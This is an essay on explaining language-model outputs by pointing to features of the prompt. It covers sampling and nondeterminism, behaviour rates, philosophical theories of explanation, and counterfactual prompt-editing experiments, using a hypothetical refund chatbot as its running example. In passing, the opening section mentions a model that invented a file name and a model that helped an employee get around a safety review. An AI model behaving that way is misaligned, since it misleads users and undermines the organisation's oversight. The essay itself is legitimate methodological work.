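# Does Citing the Prompt Explain a Language Model's Output?

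## What a prompt-based account claims, and who asks for explanations

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its prompt is all the text it receives before it answers, including the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages), the user's messages, any documents the surrounding software retrieves, and the results of any tools. Businesses and public bodies use these models to answer customers, summarise files and write code, and the models sometimes produce outputs that nobody expected.

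People often explain a model's surprising output by pointing to the prompt. They might say that a chatbot quoted last year's price because an old price list was among the retrieved documents, or that it answered in French because the customer's name looked French. A prompt-based account is a claim that a model produced an output because its prompt contained a certain feature. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) discusses everyday questions of this sort, including why a model invented a file name and why a model helped an employee get around a safety review.

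A prompt-based account claims that the prompt contained a certain feature and that the output depended on it. Anyone with the log can check the first claim by reading the prompt, but this cannot settle the second, because a long prompt contains thousands of features and most of them may have made no difference to the output.

### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the process step by step. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then scores every token in a fixed list, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long, as a candidate for the next place in the text. It computes these scores using its weights, which are numbers produced by training that no longer change once the model is in use. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they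 differ with every prompt. An operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the last one, so a word near the start of a long conversation can still affect the scores for the next token.

A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the end of the text. The whole computation runs again on the longer text, so a paragraph is produced one token at a time.

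Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with a three-token prompt ("refund", "order", "please") and four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. Softmax divides each score by a setting called temperature, then converts the results into probabilities, which therefore depend on that setting.

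| Next token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Most deployed systems sample, meaning that the decoder draws each token at random in proportion to its probability rather than always taking the top candidate. At temperature 1, the toy system therefore denies the request about once in fifty draws. A run that ends in a denial has the same prompt and weights as the others and differs only in the number supplied by the random-number generator. Each draw also affects later ones, because the token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. In a system that can act, a few different tokens may send a case to a human when another run would have opened the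 order record.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that an engineer can reproduce a sampled text exactly by fixing the weights, the prompt, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical conditions. The numerical conditions are hard to fix. In an experiment for Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers gave an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the temperature set to zero so that the decoder always took the most probable token. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

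The cause was other traffic on the server. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. A tiny error can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied candidates. When the engineers rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of variation hardly affects probabilities close to 0 or 1 but considerably affects those between 0.2 and 0.8, so it matters most when more than one candidate has a substantial probability.

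"The same question" can also get two answers simply because the prompts were different. Two customers may type the same sentence while the software adds a different account history or version of the returns policy to each. Hydari and Iqbal list this separately from sampling. The distinction matters for a prompt-based account because in this case a difference in the prompt can explain the different answers, though neither customer can see it.

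### Explaining a rate instead of a string

If the same prompt can lead to different outputs, "why did the model write this?" is an awkward question when "this" means the exact wording. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible twenty-token sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Hardly anyone wants to know why one particular sequence appeared. People want to know why the model refused or made something up, and many different sequences would count as a refusal.

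Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, address the difficulty by sorting outputs by whether they show a given characteristic, such as toxicity or a political leaning, and asking how likely a prompt is to produce it. They note that otherwise an investigator might change a word in the prompt, see the characteristic disappear, and credit the word with a change that rerunning the original prompt would also have produced.

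The thing to be explained is then a behaviour rate, the share of repeated samples from the same prompt in which a specified behaviour appears. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the same idea as "elicitation probability". Let B(o) equal 1 if output o shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The elicitation probability of a prompt x is the expected value of B(o) when o is drawn at random from the model's outputs for x, so it can take any value from 0 to 1.

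Researchers estimate the rate of a behaviour by counting. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), they sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1, asked a second model the same yes/no question about each response, and used the fraction of yes answers as the rate. If the true rate were 1.9 percent, as in the toy example, about 83 in 100 such batches would contain no denials, and the behaviour would seem not to exist. Ten samples are enough to distinguish a behaviour that nearly always appears from one that seldom does, but they are of little use for a rare failure.

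When a prompt-based account explains the rate of an output rather than a particular string, "the model refused because of this line" becomes "this line raises the share of refusals from X percent to Y percent". The second claim is easier to test, but it does not fully explain individual refusals. If a prompt leads to refusal in 70 percent of runs, a customer cannot learn from that rate alone why their conversation was one of those refused.

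### Four answers to one "why?"

In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a support chatbot on a language model that another company trained. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund, and the model replies that it cannot offer one. The shop's staff would have given the refund immediately, so they want to know why the model refused. Four people investigate, and each gives a different explanation.

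- The system prompt contains the line "Sales of clearance items are final", and the kettle was a clearance item. This is a fact about the text that the model received.
- When the customer asked for a reason, the model wrote that the message had included no photograph of the damage. This is a fact about a second output, which the model generated after the refusal and with the refusal now in its prompt.
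- While processing the message, the model computed activations that represented a final sale, and these raised the scores of the tokens with which a refusal begins. This is a fact about the computation that lies between the prompt and the output.
- The company that trained the model had tuned it on support transcripts in which staff turned down most requests for refunds. This is a fact about the history that gave the weights their values.

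The first answer is a prompt-based account. The second is a self-explanation, the model's own statement of why it produced an output. The third is a mechanistic explanation, which describes the internal parts and steps by which the model turned the prompt into the output. Goethals and colleagues similarly distinguish prompt-centric work, which varies the input, from model-centric work, which refers to the model's internals.

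Three of the four explanations can easily all be true. Training shaped the weights, the weights and the clearance line together produced the activations, and the activations produced the scores. The model's own reason fits less well because it also cites the prompt but names a different feature (no photograph) from the one the first investigator found. Both features might have contributed, or the model may have produced a reason that shops commonly give customers but that had no part in this refusal. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, raised the same doubt about people, who may reach decisions in one way and explain them in another.

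The answer that seems natural depends a good deal on what the staff compare the refusal with. If they compare this customer with yesterday's, who got a refund, the weights cannot explain the difference, because they are the same for every customer. The prompt cannot explain why the refusals stop if the shop switches to a rival's model and keeps the same prompt.

An explanation that cites training also needs a comparison, because the model may have shown the behaviour before tuning. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), the researchers first estimated how often the untuned model showed a behaviour. They credited a set of training data with eliciting it only if the tuned model's rate was above the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval around that estimate. By the same rule, the support transcripts could not be credited with the kettle refusal if the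 model had refused about as often without them.

### Who asks, and what they need

The customer, as a user, has been told that no refund is possible and has to decide whether to believe it. According to *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), individual users want to know whether they can check what an answer is based on and get the same result when they check again. Sampling already makes it harder to get the same result. Lipton adds that trust depends on which cases a model gets right as well as how often it is right. If a chatbot is reliable on delivery dates but unreliable on damaged goods, the customer should believe it only about delivery dates. An explanation helps this customer if it shows which kind of question they asked.

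A developer at the shop wants the refusals to stop, so she needs a cause she can change. Of the four causes in the kettle case, the line in the system prompt is the only one she can change quickly, because another company holds the weights. She also needs to know that rewriting the line will stop the refusals without leading the model to refund everything. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed fifteen practitioners and researchers about why they use explanation methods. Several mentioned debugging and accountability, but the most common motive was to justify a model's outputs to users, clients or regulators. An explanation written to reassure a client may not help anyone fix the fault.

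For an auditor, the kettle is one case among thousands, and a useful explanation predicts the others, such as whether the model would also refuse a cracked kettle at full price or a clearance toaster that caught fire. Lipton retells a medical example that shows why good past performance is not enough for this purpose. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in its data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Someone who knew what the prediction was based on could foresee this failure, which did not show in the accuracy figures. Auditors of language models also have the practical problem of whether they can reconstruct what a system did without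 privileged access from the vendor, which *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* lists as their main question.

A researcher with no interest in refunds may want to know which activations carried the information about the clearance sale and how later steps used it to compute the refusal. Goethals and colleagues, who argue for working from the prompt, object that research on internals requires deep expertise, transfers poorly between model architectures, and may not produce anything other people can use. The last objection matters little to someone studying the computation itself.

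The last person who might ask for an explanation is the one harmed by the decision, here again the customer, who now wants the money back. European law gives some people in this position a right to an explanation. Lipton reasons that if decisions must be contestable, a useful explanation must state its reasoning in claims that could turn out false, and must offer some way to dispute them and change the decision if they are false. Citing the clearance line meets the first requirement well, since the customer can reply that the kettle was not on clearance, or that a rule about final sales does not cover broken goods. A list of activations contains nothing the customer can dispute. Citing the missing photograph does give the customer something to respond to, but if its absence played no part in the refusal, the customer will send a photograph and may well be refused again.

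*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formality and accountability that regulators and auditors require may conflict with the simplicity that end users want and the efficiency that developers want. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people, who wanted explanations that reflect what the model really does and are also easy to understand. Eleven of them considered their current methods insufficient. Fifteen interviews are too few to generalise from, and many of the projects involved sorting texts into categories, where the output is a single label and is simpler to explain than an open-ended reply.

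### Two senses of "interpretability"

Part of the disagreement over explanations is about the word "interpretability", which researchers use in at least two senses. In the narrow sense, it means understanding a model's internal workings, while in the broad sense it covers any informative account of the model's outputs, even one that doesn't describe those workings.

Lipton concluded a decade ago that "interpretability" did not refer to a single concept. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which can be useful even when the mechanism is unknown, as when a diagnostic model supports its verdict with similar past cases. Usage has not settled since. Of the fifteen people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, ten tied "interpretability" to a model's internals, ten tied "explainability" to its outputs regardless of the internals, and seven were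 content to use the two words interchangeably. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the field, reverses this, using "interpretability" for the relation between inputs and outputs and "explainability" for the internal procedure. *GFGE* (2026) defines interpretability more broadly, as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from an event, a representation, a model or an account.

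In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig also distinguish a narrow view from a broad one, but they define the two differently. Their narrow view covers explanations of both a model and its outputs, and their broad view adds explanations of other things connected with the model, such as what it has found in scientific data.

In the kettle case, citing the clearance line counts as interpretability in the broad sense if the staff learn something about the refusal from it, but not in the narrow sense, because nobody has looked inside the model. Two engineers could agree on every fact about the refusal and still disagree about whether they had interpreted the model, which is why Lipton asked anyone making a claim about interpretability to choose a specific definition first.

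## What theories of explanation require

Engineers who disagree about the word "interpretability" can still ask whether the clearance line explains why the customer got no refund. Philosophers of science have argued about such questions for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, most of the recent debate assumes that science sometimes gives explanations rather than "mere description", and a theory of explanation has to describe their structure. The theories differ on what would make "the model refused because its prompt contained the clearance line" an explanation, and some require more than a prompt can provide.

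### Changing the cause to see what happens

James Woodward's interventionist theory suits prompts well because it defines explanation by what would happen if something were different. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward 2000) argues against the view that every explanation must cite a law of nature. Philosophers usually take laws to hold without exception, and sciences such as biology and economics have few generalisations like that, yet they seem to explain things. In Woodward's theory, X explains Y if intervening on X would change Y. The generalisation that connects them must be invariant, meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions on X. It may have exceptions and may break down outside a limited range.

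Woodward's main example is a gas in a rigid container. When the gas heats up, its pressure rises. The ideal gas law explains the rise because it also gives the pressure the gas would have had at a different temperature or in a larger container. Woodward calls questions about such alternatives "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. An argument can predict an outcome correctly without answering any of them. For example, one can argue that Mr Jones will not get pregnant because he takes birth control pills and no man who takes them gets pregnant. The pills don't explain why he doesn't get pregnant, since he wouldn't get pregnant without them either.

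Prompts contain many lines that work like Mr Jones's pills. If a shop instructs its chatbot never to write in Latin and the chatbot answers in English, the output fits the instruction, but the chatbot would almost certainly have answered in English without the instruction.

Woodward sets four conditions for an intervention on X that tests a generalisation relating X to Y. The intervention must change X, and the generalisation must predict that this change will change Y. The intervention must also affect Y only through X, and it must not be correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those on the path through X. He illustrates the last two conditions with a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so readings predict storms. If someone sets the dial high or low at random and nails it in place, the readings no longer predict storms.

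Anyone who looks for causes in a shop's chat logs can make the barometer mistake. Suppose the shop adds the clearance line every January, along with a line asking the model to protect profit margins. Conversations with the clearance line will then contain more refusals even if that line has no effect. To find out whether it does, an investigator has to make a counterfactual edit, a change to the prompt made to see whether the behaviour rate changes, and keep everything else the same. Even a careful edit can have side effects. Woodward mentions drug trials in which patients learn that they are in the treatment group and recover partly because they are hopeful. Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt and moves later sentences closer to the beginning, and either change might affect the answer. Replacing it with an irrelevant sentence of the same length removes some of this doubt.

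The paper deals with general or repeatable outcomes and leaves aside single events and overdetermination, where either of two causes would have been enough. Its theory therefore covers a behaviour rate, which is repeatable, but not one customer's refusal. Overdetermination is a practical problem in long prompts. If the clearance line and a retrieved returns policy both rule out refunds on clearance goods, an investigator who deletes each one separately will see no change and may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

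Some systems answer what-if questions exactly. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes a clinic that fast-tracks a patient whose score reaches 2.

An abnormal heart trace adds 1 to a patient's score, a raised level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) adds 1, age over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear non-cardiac cause subtracts 1. A seventy-year-old with an abnormal trace and raised troponin scores 2.5 and goes ahead. The raised troponin explains this decision, because with a normal level the score would be 1.5 and the patient would wait. Age does not explain it, because at sixty the patient would score 2 and still go ahead.

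A language model has no short list of terms with fixed effects. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* concludes that a chatbot can supply plausible reasons on demand but often lacks a stable structure in which each edit has a determinate effect. This does not rule out explanations that cite the prompt, because investigators can still measure an edit's effect by counting outputs, but it does mean that an effect measured in one prompt may not carry over to another.

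*Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* illustrates how a causal link can depend on its surroundings. In its example, Samantha cannot read because she lives in a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Changing the genes that affect her skin colour would change whether she learned to read, but only because of how people there treat her. Similarly, the clearance line might produce refusals only when the prompt also contains an instruction to be strict. The line would still be a cause, but an explanation that left out that instruction would mislead anyone who applied it to other prompts.

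### Rather than what?

An intervention compares two situations, but people who ask "why?" seldom say which two they have in mind. Contrastive theories make the comparison part of the question, which in full is "why P rather than Q?", where Q, the foil, is something that did not happen. The philosopher Khalifa gives the example of a student, Jane, who did well in chemistry. Explaining why Jane rather than John did well is very different from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology. Working harder than John may explain the first, but it does not explain the second if she works equally hard at both subjects.

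Many contrastivists accept the Difference Condition, the rule that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. In the kettle example, this rule gives a different answer for each foil.

| Question | What differs | Where the explanation can lie |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse here but grant a refund in another conversation? | The prompt | A feature of the prompt |
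| Why did this model refuse when another model, given the same prompt, granted the refund? | The model | Its weights and training |
| Why did the model refuse on this run but not on the next, with the same prompt and settings? | The random draw, or tiny numerical differences | Neither the prompt nor the training |
| Why did the model refuse rather than ask for a photograph? | Two possible outputs of one prompt | Anything that favoured refusing over asking |

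The prompt still matters when the comparison is with another model. The clearance line may raise the first model's refusal rate a great deal and the other model's only slightly. The line itself cannot explain why the models respond to it differently, because both received it.

People who ask why often leave the foil unstated. A shop manager who asks why the model refused probably expected a refund, while a customer who has already accepted the refusal may want to know why it was so curt. An investigator who guesses the wrong foil can give a true answer that doesn't help the person who asked.

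Some philosophers deny that every explanation needs a foil. Wesley Salmon held that an explanation of an event may show that the event was very improbable. In the toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, the model denies a request in 1.9 percent of runs at temperature 1. Someone who follows Salmon can say that the prompt, the weights and the temperature explain a denial just as well as they explain the far more common order lookup, because the same probabilities govern both. A contrastivist will answer that these facts do not explain why this run ended in a denial rather than a lookup. Both can agree on what explains the 1.9 percent rate, which is another reason to explain the rate rather than the outcome of a single run.

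### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) distinguishes two kinds of cause that people often confuse. When a room cools and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause, because it sets off the process. The electrician's work in wiring the thermostat to the furnace is a structuring cause, because it is the reason that a fall in temperature turns on the furnace rather than, say, a light. The fall in temperature explains why the furnace came on at six o'clock, but explaining why cold makes this thermostat turn on a furnace requires citing the wiring.

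In the kettle case, the text in the prompt triggered the refusal, and training is the structuring cause that gave such text its effect on the model. A human sales assistant who read "Sales of clearance items are final" might well assume it did not cover goods that arrived broken. If the shop's staff ask why the model applied the rule to a cracked kettle, quoting the line again will not help them. They need to know why the model reads such rules so strictly, and its tuning on support transcripts may be the reason.

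The distinction between triggering and structuring causes does not map neatly onto prompt and training, however. The system prompt stays the same while customers' messages change. From the shop's point of view, the developer who wrote the clearance line also supplied a structuring cause, because she set up the chatbot to refuse when a customer asks for a refund. The line is a trigger if one is explaining the model's response to the whole prompt, and a structuring cause if one is explaining the chatbot's response to a customer.

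Training also differs from the weights it produces. The weights correspond to the wiring, and training to the electrician's work. An engineer could discover exactly how the weights turn the clearance line into a refusal without learning which transcripts set those weights, and the reverse is also possible.

Like a claim about a trigger, a claim about a structuring cause needs support from a counterfactual, in this case that the line would have had less effect if the company had trained the model differently. The shop cannot test this directly, because it cannot train another model. The claim may still be true on Woodward's theory, because an explanation depends on what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone can carry it out.

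### The mechanist objection

Suppose that an investigator runs the kettle prompt 100 times and gets 70 refusals, then removes the clearance line and gets 6. Mechanists would accept the result but deny that it explains much. Mechanists such as Carl Craver hold that an explanation identifies the parts of a system, what they do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) says that such explanations show how regularities arise from causal structure, rather than only describing them. Mechanists would therefore treat the difference between 6 and 70 refusals as a phenomenon, meaning a fact that needs explaining.

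One reason for this view is that systems can behave alike but work differently. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. Holtzman and Tan (2025) recount in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* how researchers reverse-engineered small networks that had learned modular addition and found that the networks turned addition into rotation around a circle. Later work found that networks can learn other strategies for the same task, so correct sums alone do not reveal which strategy a network uses.

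Still, a proper counterfactual edit gives more than "mere description". On these figures, the clearance line makes refusals more frequent, whereas a barometer reading describes the weather without affecting it. The investigator has found a cause, even though she does not know the steps by which it leads to refusals.

Peter Lipton (1991), in *Contrastive Explanations*, drew a distinction that resolves part of the disagreement. (He is not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.) On a causal model of explanation, we explain an event by giving its causes, but we explain a causal regularity by giving the mechanism that links cause and effect. For example, we explain why smoking causes cancer by describing how smoke produces the disease, not by looking for a cause of that connection.

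A doctor can therefore cite smoking to explain a patient's cancer without explaining why smoking is dangerous. The shop can cite the clearance line to explain why refusals rose on the day the developer added it. If someone then asks why that line makes the model refuse, the mechanists are right that repeating the two rates doesn't answer the question. The theories are also easier to combine than the dispute makes them appear, since Khalifa counts Craver's work on neuroscience among the support for contrastivism.

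### Prompting as behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan argue that work with prompts is not inferior to work on internals. They distinguish prompt engineering, which searches for a prompt that performs well, from prompt science, which uses prompts to discover and confirm regularities in a model's outputs. Claims in prompt science have to be falsifiable. For example, anyone can check the claim that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves a model's accuracy on mathematics tests. They compare studying language models to meeting an intelligent alien species. Playing simple card games with the aliens could teach us things that dissecting them would hardly reveal.

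Holtzman and Tan's philosophical case draws on David Marr, who proposed three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system does and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes it uses, and the implementation level concerns how these are physically realised. Holtzman and Tan think that prompting works best at the computational level and research on a model's internals works best at the implementation level, and that the two meet at the algorithmic level.

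Research on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, illustrates the computational level. Researchers varied the shift and found that a model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse on others. They found this pattern without examining the model's internals, and it is evidence about the training data, and hence about a structuring cause.

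An account based on a single prompt explains less than the cipher study does. "The model refused because of the clearance line" is one observation about one prompt. A computational-level explanation would be more like "the model lets a rule about final sales override a rule about faulty goods". To support it, an investigator would need many prompts with different goods and rules.

Holtzman and Tan also argue that both kinds of research intervene on causes, but at different levels of the system. Researchers who study internals change weights or activations, while those who study prompts change the input, which training has prepared the model to respond to. Woodward's theory treats the two kinds of research equally, since it does not require a cause to lie inside the system whose behaviour it explains.

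Holtzman and Tan's strongest argument concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the output. They write that the only completely faithful explanation is the computational graph for the particular output, the full record of the operations that produced it. Everyone agrees that such a record would be useless as an explanation, so an explanation needs some virtue besides faithfulness. They think prompting often provides it by giving accounts that people can understand and use.

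Mechanists can reasonably reply that an explanation can be faithful without being complete. A mechanistic explanation includes only the parts that matter. The full graph is useless as an explanation, but this is a problem only for those who demand completeness, and mechanists need not demand it. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the true one. They propose judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

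The mechanist can add that a rule inferred from prompts is only as reliable as the set of prompts tested. Two models may have learned different procedures that give the same outputs on every tested prompt, and an investigator who knew the procedures could say where their outputs would differ. Holtzman and Tan's historical examples show that prompting is a productive way to discover what models can do, but they do not answer this point, because a mechanist would still want to explain each newly discovered regularity.

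Experiments must determine how often researchers can identify such procedures in large models, and Holtzman and Tan doubt that current methods scale well. Even so, the two papers agree on a good deal. Holtzman and Tan call the approaches complementary, and Williams and colleagues call the division between "behavioural" and "mechanistic" study misleading at best, because researchers use behaviour to identify which phenomena need a mechanistic explanation and which proposed mechanisms could be right.

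### What the listener already believes

On pragmatic theories, what counts as an explanation also depends partly on the person asking. Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, whose context helps determine the foil (the alternative being contrasted with what happened) and which kinds of factor are relevant. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl included the listener in a formal definition. According to *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, they define an explanation relative to an agent's epistemic state, roughly the causal models that the agent considers possible and a probability for each.

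Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) apply a similar idea to AI in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*. Their definition starts from counterfactual explanation, which cites facts without which the output would have been different. They argue that a good explanation must also take into account how strongly the listener already believes each fact it could cite.

The refusal depended on two facts: the prompt contained a rule against refunds on clearance items, and the kettle was a clearance item. The developer who wrote the rule may think that the kettle was full price, so she needs to hear that it was on clearance. A warehouse worker who put the clearance sticker on the box needs to hear about the rule. Both facts pass the counterfactual test, so the investigator cannot use that test alone to decide which to mention.

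Mahon and colleagues argue that their definition helps show why good explanations of language-model outputs are hard to produce. The kettle case shows some of the difficulty. Many facts in a prompt have an effect only in combination, and the explainer would need some idea of what the listener believes about each relevant fact. Listeners also have beliefs about how a reader would normally respond to the text. Someone who expects the model to make an exception for broken goods, as a person would, will find the clearance line puzzling as an explanation even after learning that it was in the prompt.

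Taking the listener into account also carries a risk, because people can find a false explanation satisfying. A customer who thinks chatbots are less helpful to rude users may readily accept that the model refused because the message was rude. Under the counterfactual part of the definition, rudeness is not the explanation if the model refuses polite messages just as often.

### If the whole prompt causes every output

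A simple objection to all prompt-based accounts is that they are uninformative. The model computes every output from its entire prompt, so saying that an output occurred because of the prompt is like saying that a house burned down because there was oxygen in the air.

The objection succeeds against anyone who says only "it was something in the prompt". That statement answers none of Woodward's what-if questions, because it does not specify which change to the prompt would have led to which output. It is like explaining the pressure of a gas by saying that pressure depends on the state of the gas.

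The objection fails against a claim about a particular feature, because such a claim can be false. A feature may affect the scores but have almost no effect on the behaviour. In the toy example, the probability of a denial is about 1.92 percent. If a stray comma raises the score for denying the request by 0.01, the probability rises to 1.94 percent, a difference too small for anyone at the shop to notice. If a line about final sales raises the score by 3, the probability rises to 28.3 percent. Both the comma and the line causally influenced the output, but only the line helps to explain why denials became common.

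How large an influence must be to count as an explanation depends on the purpose of the inquiry. The shop might ignore a rise of one percentage point in how often a harmless change of tone occurs, but the same rise in dangerous advice about a faulty appliance could matter a great deal. The investigator should report the size of the influence and judge whether it is large enough for the purpose at hand.

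Absences raise a similar problem. The model would probably have granted the refund if the prompt had contained the line "Always refund damaged goods", a note that the customer was the shop's owner, or any of countless other sentences. Listing every missing sentence as an explanation would be absurd. Comparing the refusal with a conversation that ended in a refund narrows the list. If yesterday's customer attached a photograph and got a refund, the missing photograph is a difference worth testing. Neither conversation included a note about the owner, so its absence cannot explain why they ended differently.

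### Standards for a prompt-based account

Together, these arguments suggest six standards that an investigator can check without looking inside the model. An account can meet all six without explaining how the prompt feature has its effect, which is what a mechanist wants to know.

- A stated contrast. The investigator says what she is comparing the output with, for example "the model refused this customer, but it grants refunds when the same message concerns a full-price kettle".
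- A measured difference. She reports the behaviour rate with and without the feature, and the number of samples behind each. Seventy refusals in 100 runs against 6 in 100 is strong evidence, but 3 in 10 against 1 in 10 could easily be chance.
- Stability under rewording. She replaces the line with others that mean the same, such as "We do not take back clearance stock". If the refusals disappear, the cause was something about the original wording, and she should not say that the model was following the policy. Holtzman and Tan regard this sensitivity as useful evidence about what influences a model, even though it makes prompts harder to write.
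- Prediction of new cases. Before running any new prompts, she writes down what the account implies for them: the model should refuse a refund on a clearance toaster and grant one on a full-price kettle. Researchers use the term counterfactual simulatability for the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour on changed inputs. A line that explains only the conversation in which she found it will do badly here.
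- Fit to the listener. The account cites a fact that made a difference and that the listener did not already know or believe. She can check this by asking what the listener thought beforehand, and whether the explanation changes what they expect the model to do next.
- A statement of what is held fixed. She names the model version, the decoder settings and the parts of the prompt that stayed the same, and describes the range of inputs that she tried. The range matters because an explanation can be sufficient for some inputs and insufficient for others. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, study the sufficiency of models' written explanations, and the result depends on the distribution of inputs against which one judges them. "The clearance line causes refusals" may hold for messages about kettles in English and fail for messages in French,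 and a reader can know this only if the investigator says which messages she used.

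## Experiments that edit the prompt

An investigator can test whether a line in the prompt influenced the output by deleting the line and running the model again. Sampling alone can change the answer, so she learns very little from one run of each prompt. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes comparing single outputs as a common approach and recommends comparing the whole range of outputs that each prompt produces instead.

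### Comparing two behaviour rates

For a behaviour that a reply either shows or does not show, the experiment has six steps.

1. Define the behaviour precisely enough that two readers would agree about any given reply. "Refuses a refund" needs a ruling on replies that offer store credit.
2. Choose a way to detect it, such as a human reader, a keyword rule or a second model. Whoever or whatever labels the replies should not know which prompt produced them.
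3. Sample the original prompt many times.
4. Change one feature of the prompt and leave the rest alone.
5. Sample the edited prompt as many times, with the same model and settings. Alternating the two prompts protects against an unannounced model update halfway through.
6. Compare the two behaviour rates and calculate the uncertainty.

Let x be the original prompt, x′ the edited prompt, M the model and s the settings, such as temperature. The effect of the feature on behaviour B is a difference between two probabilities:

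effect = P(B | x, M, s) − P(B | x′, M, s)

With estimated rates p and p′, each from n samples, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√[ p(1 − p)/n + p′(1 − p′)/n ]

and the estimated effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval.

Detection errors usually make an effect look smaller. If a detector catches 90 percent of refusals and wrongly flags 5 percent of other replies, a true fall in the refusal rate from 80 to 10 percent would look like a fall from 73 to 13.5 percent. The problem is worse if the edit changes the style of the replies and the detector responds to style, because the investigator may then measure a difference that does not exist.

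Some changes in output can't be measured with a yes/no question, so Rauba and colleagues use a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. They compare the original prompt's outputs with one another, then with the edited prompt's outputs, and measure how far the two sets of scores differ. To check whether chance could explain the difference, they pool all the outputs, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

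In one experiment, researchers added an instruction to act in a certain role to a health question. Four of the roles were medical and served as control edits, meaning changes that ought to make no difference. GPT-4's answers did not shift significantly for any of the medical roles, but they did for two of the four other roles, a comedian and a conference reviewer. The answers of Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, shifted for three of the medical roles and none of the others. Without control edits, an investigator cannot tell whether a model's answer changed because of the suspicious line or because the prompt was edited at all.

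When an investigator tests many edits, a few will seem to matter by chance. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of edits. With twenty edits, each would need a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05.

### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

These steps are for an investigator who already suspects a particular feature of the prompt. Goethals and colleagues developed an algorithm that searches for such a feature. They started from counterfactual explanations of simpler AI systems, such as telling a loan applicant that she would have got the loan if she had asked for $16,000 less. They identified four obstacles to doing the same for generated text.

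- A loan decision has two possible values, but a generated text can differ from another in countless ways. They therefore pass each output to a downstream classifier, a second program that judges whether the text has the characteristic of interest. The model and the classifier together then behave like a system that makes a decision.
- Older methods usually treat the input as an unordered set of features, while the order and structure of words matter in a prompt. They let the user choose the units to test, which might be words, sentences or whole documents.
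- The investigator has to decide what to put in place of a removed unit, and which combinations to try. They mostly use masking, which replaces the unit with underscores so that the model can still tell that something was there.
- The same prompt can produce different outputs. They sample each version repeatedly, combine the classifier's results into one score, and set a threshold for that score.

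A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of units that moves the score across the threshold when masked, and that loses this effect if any unit is dropped from the set. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, was run 100 times on the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The stories were negative on average. Removing "horrible" made the average positive, although many of the stories were still negative. If the threshold had been stricter, such as requiring almost no very negative stories, "horrible" would not have been a sufficient explanation.

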